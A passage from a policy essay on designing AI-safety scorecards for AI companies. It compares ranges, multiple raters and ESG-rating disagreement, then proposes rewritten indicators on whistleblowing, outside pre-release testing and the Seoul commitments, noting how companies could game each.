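| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45–0.85 |

Meta is clearly ahead, while the other three overlap. A company that gained 0.07 by signing something would have nothing to announce.

Wide fixed bands, such as one to five stars, are less useful because they create new thresholds. Companies just below a threshold would have a strong reason to find a few more points, much as ambulance trusts with an eight-minute target had response times bunched just inside it.

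Ranges are less exciting than ranks, which could be a serious drawback, since college applicants apparently ignored U.S. News data that came without a rank. If journalists lose interest in a scorecard, companies have less reason to game it but also less reason to improve. But ranges would still show large gaps, such as the one between Anthropic and xAI.

### Several independent raters

If several raters use different evidence, gaming one rating does little to raise a company's scores on the others. But the ratings may then disagree so much that readers can't tell which one to believe. This has happened with ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance issues.

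Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six ESG raters in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022). The correlation between two raters' scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, compared with 0.92 for the credit ratings of Moody's and Standard & Poor's (1 would be perfect agreement). They traced the disagreement to three sources:

- **Measurement (56%).** Raters measure the same quality in different ways. One might judge how a company treats its workers by how many leave, and another by how many take it to court.
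- **Scope (38%).** Raters cover different subjects. One may include lobbying while another leaves it out.
- **Weight (6%).** Raters disagree about how much each subject matters.

They also found that raters who scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in others. Some of the disagreement between raters may therefore come from their general impressions of the company.

When ratings differ in scope, as SaferAI's and FAR.AI's do, a reader can learn something from each. Disagreements about measurement are more worrying, because at least one rater may be measuring the quality badly. If AI raters published their data in a common format, outsiders could tell which kind of disagreement they were seeing.

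More raters help only if their mistakes are independent. Suppose each rater's error has a variance of 1. The average of three raters with unrelated errors has a variance of 0.33. If all three rely on the same system card and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls only to 0.87:

(1 + 2 × 0.8) / 3 = 0.87

Today's AI scorecards look more like the second case, because a false statement in a framework could mislead both SaferAI and the AI Safety Index.

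Competition also makes it harder for a rater to give weak evidence, such as documents, a low weight, because the rater may lose readers to one that seems to use all the information. Frankel and Kartik suggest that a competitive market would settle at their model's weight of 0.68 instead of 0.59. In the simple case, this raises the error only slightly, from 0.29 to 0.32.

The European Union regulates ESG raters without requiring their ratings to agree. Regulation 2024/3005, which has applied since July 2026, requires raters operating in the EU to get authorisation from the EU's financial markets authority and to disclose their methods. A rater that combines environmental, social and governance scores into one must also publish the weight of each. The regulation restricts raters from selling services such as consulting alongside their ratings, which would address the kind of conflict of interest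 that Chirikov studied at QS.

Similar rules for AI scorecards would help readers compare them and might have prevented SaferAI from rating a framework it had helped write. But most AI raters are small non-profits that may not be able to afford authorisation, and governments could use authorisation to silence a critical rater. A voluntary code on methods and conflicts of interest would be cheaper, though a rater with something to hide could refuse to sign.

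### Three indicators rewritten

The AI Safety Index has indicators for whistleblowing policies, outside testing before release and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul. Each indicator could give most of its credit for things a company can't produce just by writing. The versions below use an invented 10-point scale.

**Whistleblowing.** The Future of Life Institute currently scores how accessible and complete a company's policy is and how well it matches good practice, with a separate indicator for the company's record. The rewritten indicator combines them:

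- 1 point for publishing a policy that covers safety concerns.
- 2 points if an outside lawyer confirms that employment and severance contracts don't stop people from reporting.
- 3 points if an auditor confirms from the records that the company investigates reports and answers the people who make them.
- 4 points for the results of an anonymous survey of current and recent staff, which an outside organisation runs.

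A new Illinois law will make the auditor's part easier. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large developers must have an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it and quarterly summaries to directors. If 12 reports stayed open for three months each, an auditor should find about 36 updates.

A company could game a rating based on complaint records and a staff survey by treating safety complaints as ordinary personnel disputes, which would keep them out of the records. It could also send meaningless updates on time, or hint to staff before the survey that a bad result would lower the value of their shares. A company with no reports is hard to score, because its staff may have no concerns or may be afraid to raise them. Raters should give it no points for its records and use the survey to tell which is the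 case.

**Outside testing before release.** The current indicator already asks about testers' independence, access and freedom to publish, but much of the evidence comes from the companies. In the rewritten version, the tester has to confirm the facts directly to the rater:

- 1 point for naming every outside tester the company hired.
- 3 points if testers had at least three weeks with a version close to the final model, with its safety filters off.
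- 3 points if they finished before the company began using the model widely inside its own business.
- 3 points if they can publish their findings without the company's approval, apart from removing dangerous details.

Few companies would score well now. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that testers need its approval to publish results of pre-release tests, and that it has the final say over what appears in its system cards. Google DeepMind also has the final say over its own. OpenAI would also miss the points for timing, because its outside tests finished after broad internal use of the model. Meta's outside tests finished before such use, which could earn it those 3 points if its testers confirmed this.

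A company could still choose testers who are friendly, inexperienced or short of money. It could give them three weeks with a model and then change the model just before release, or schedule the tests over a holiday. Testers who hope for more work may also report better testing conditions than they had. Choosing testers at random from an approved list and paying them from a shared fund, as in Gujarat, would reduce these problems, but the companies would have to agree to it.

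**The Seoul commitments.** Companies that signed in 2024 promised to define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Signing costs nothing, so the rewritten indicator gives no points for it. It looks at the company's latest major release instead:

- 2 points if the company had published clear danger thresholds and the tests for them at least six months earlier.
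- 4 points if an auditor confirms that someone with the authority to stop the release made a written decision before it, based on the test results.
- 4 points if the auditor finds that the company put in place every safeguard that its thresholds required, before release.

A company that publishes good thresholds and does nothing else gets 2 points. A company can get all 10 without signing the declaration if it follows the same procedure, which also removes the objection that the indicator rewards agreement with the declaration.

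The easiest way to game this version is to set the thresholds so high that no model reaches them. The company would then need no extra safeguards and could earn full marks with a short memo. A rater could ask independent experts whether the thresholds are reasonable, but experts disagree about how much AI risk is acceptable, and a company could find some who support its choice. The company could also run tests too weak to show that a dangerous model has reached a threshold. The auditor would still correctly confirm that the company had followed its procedure.
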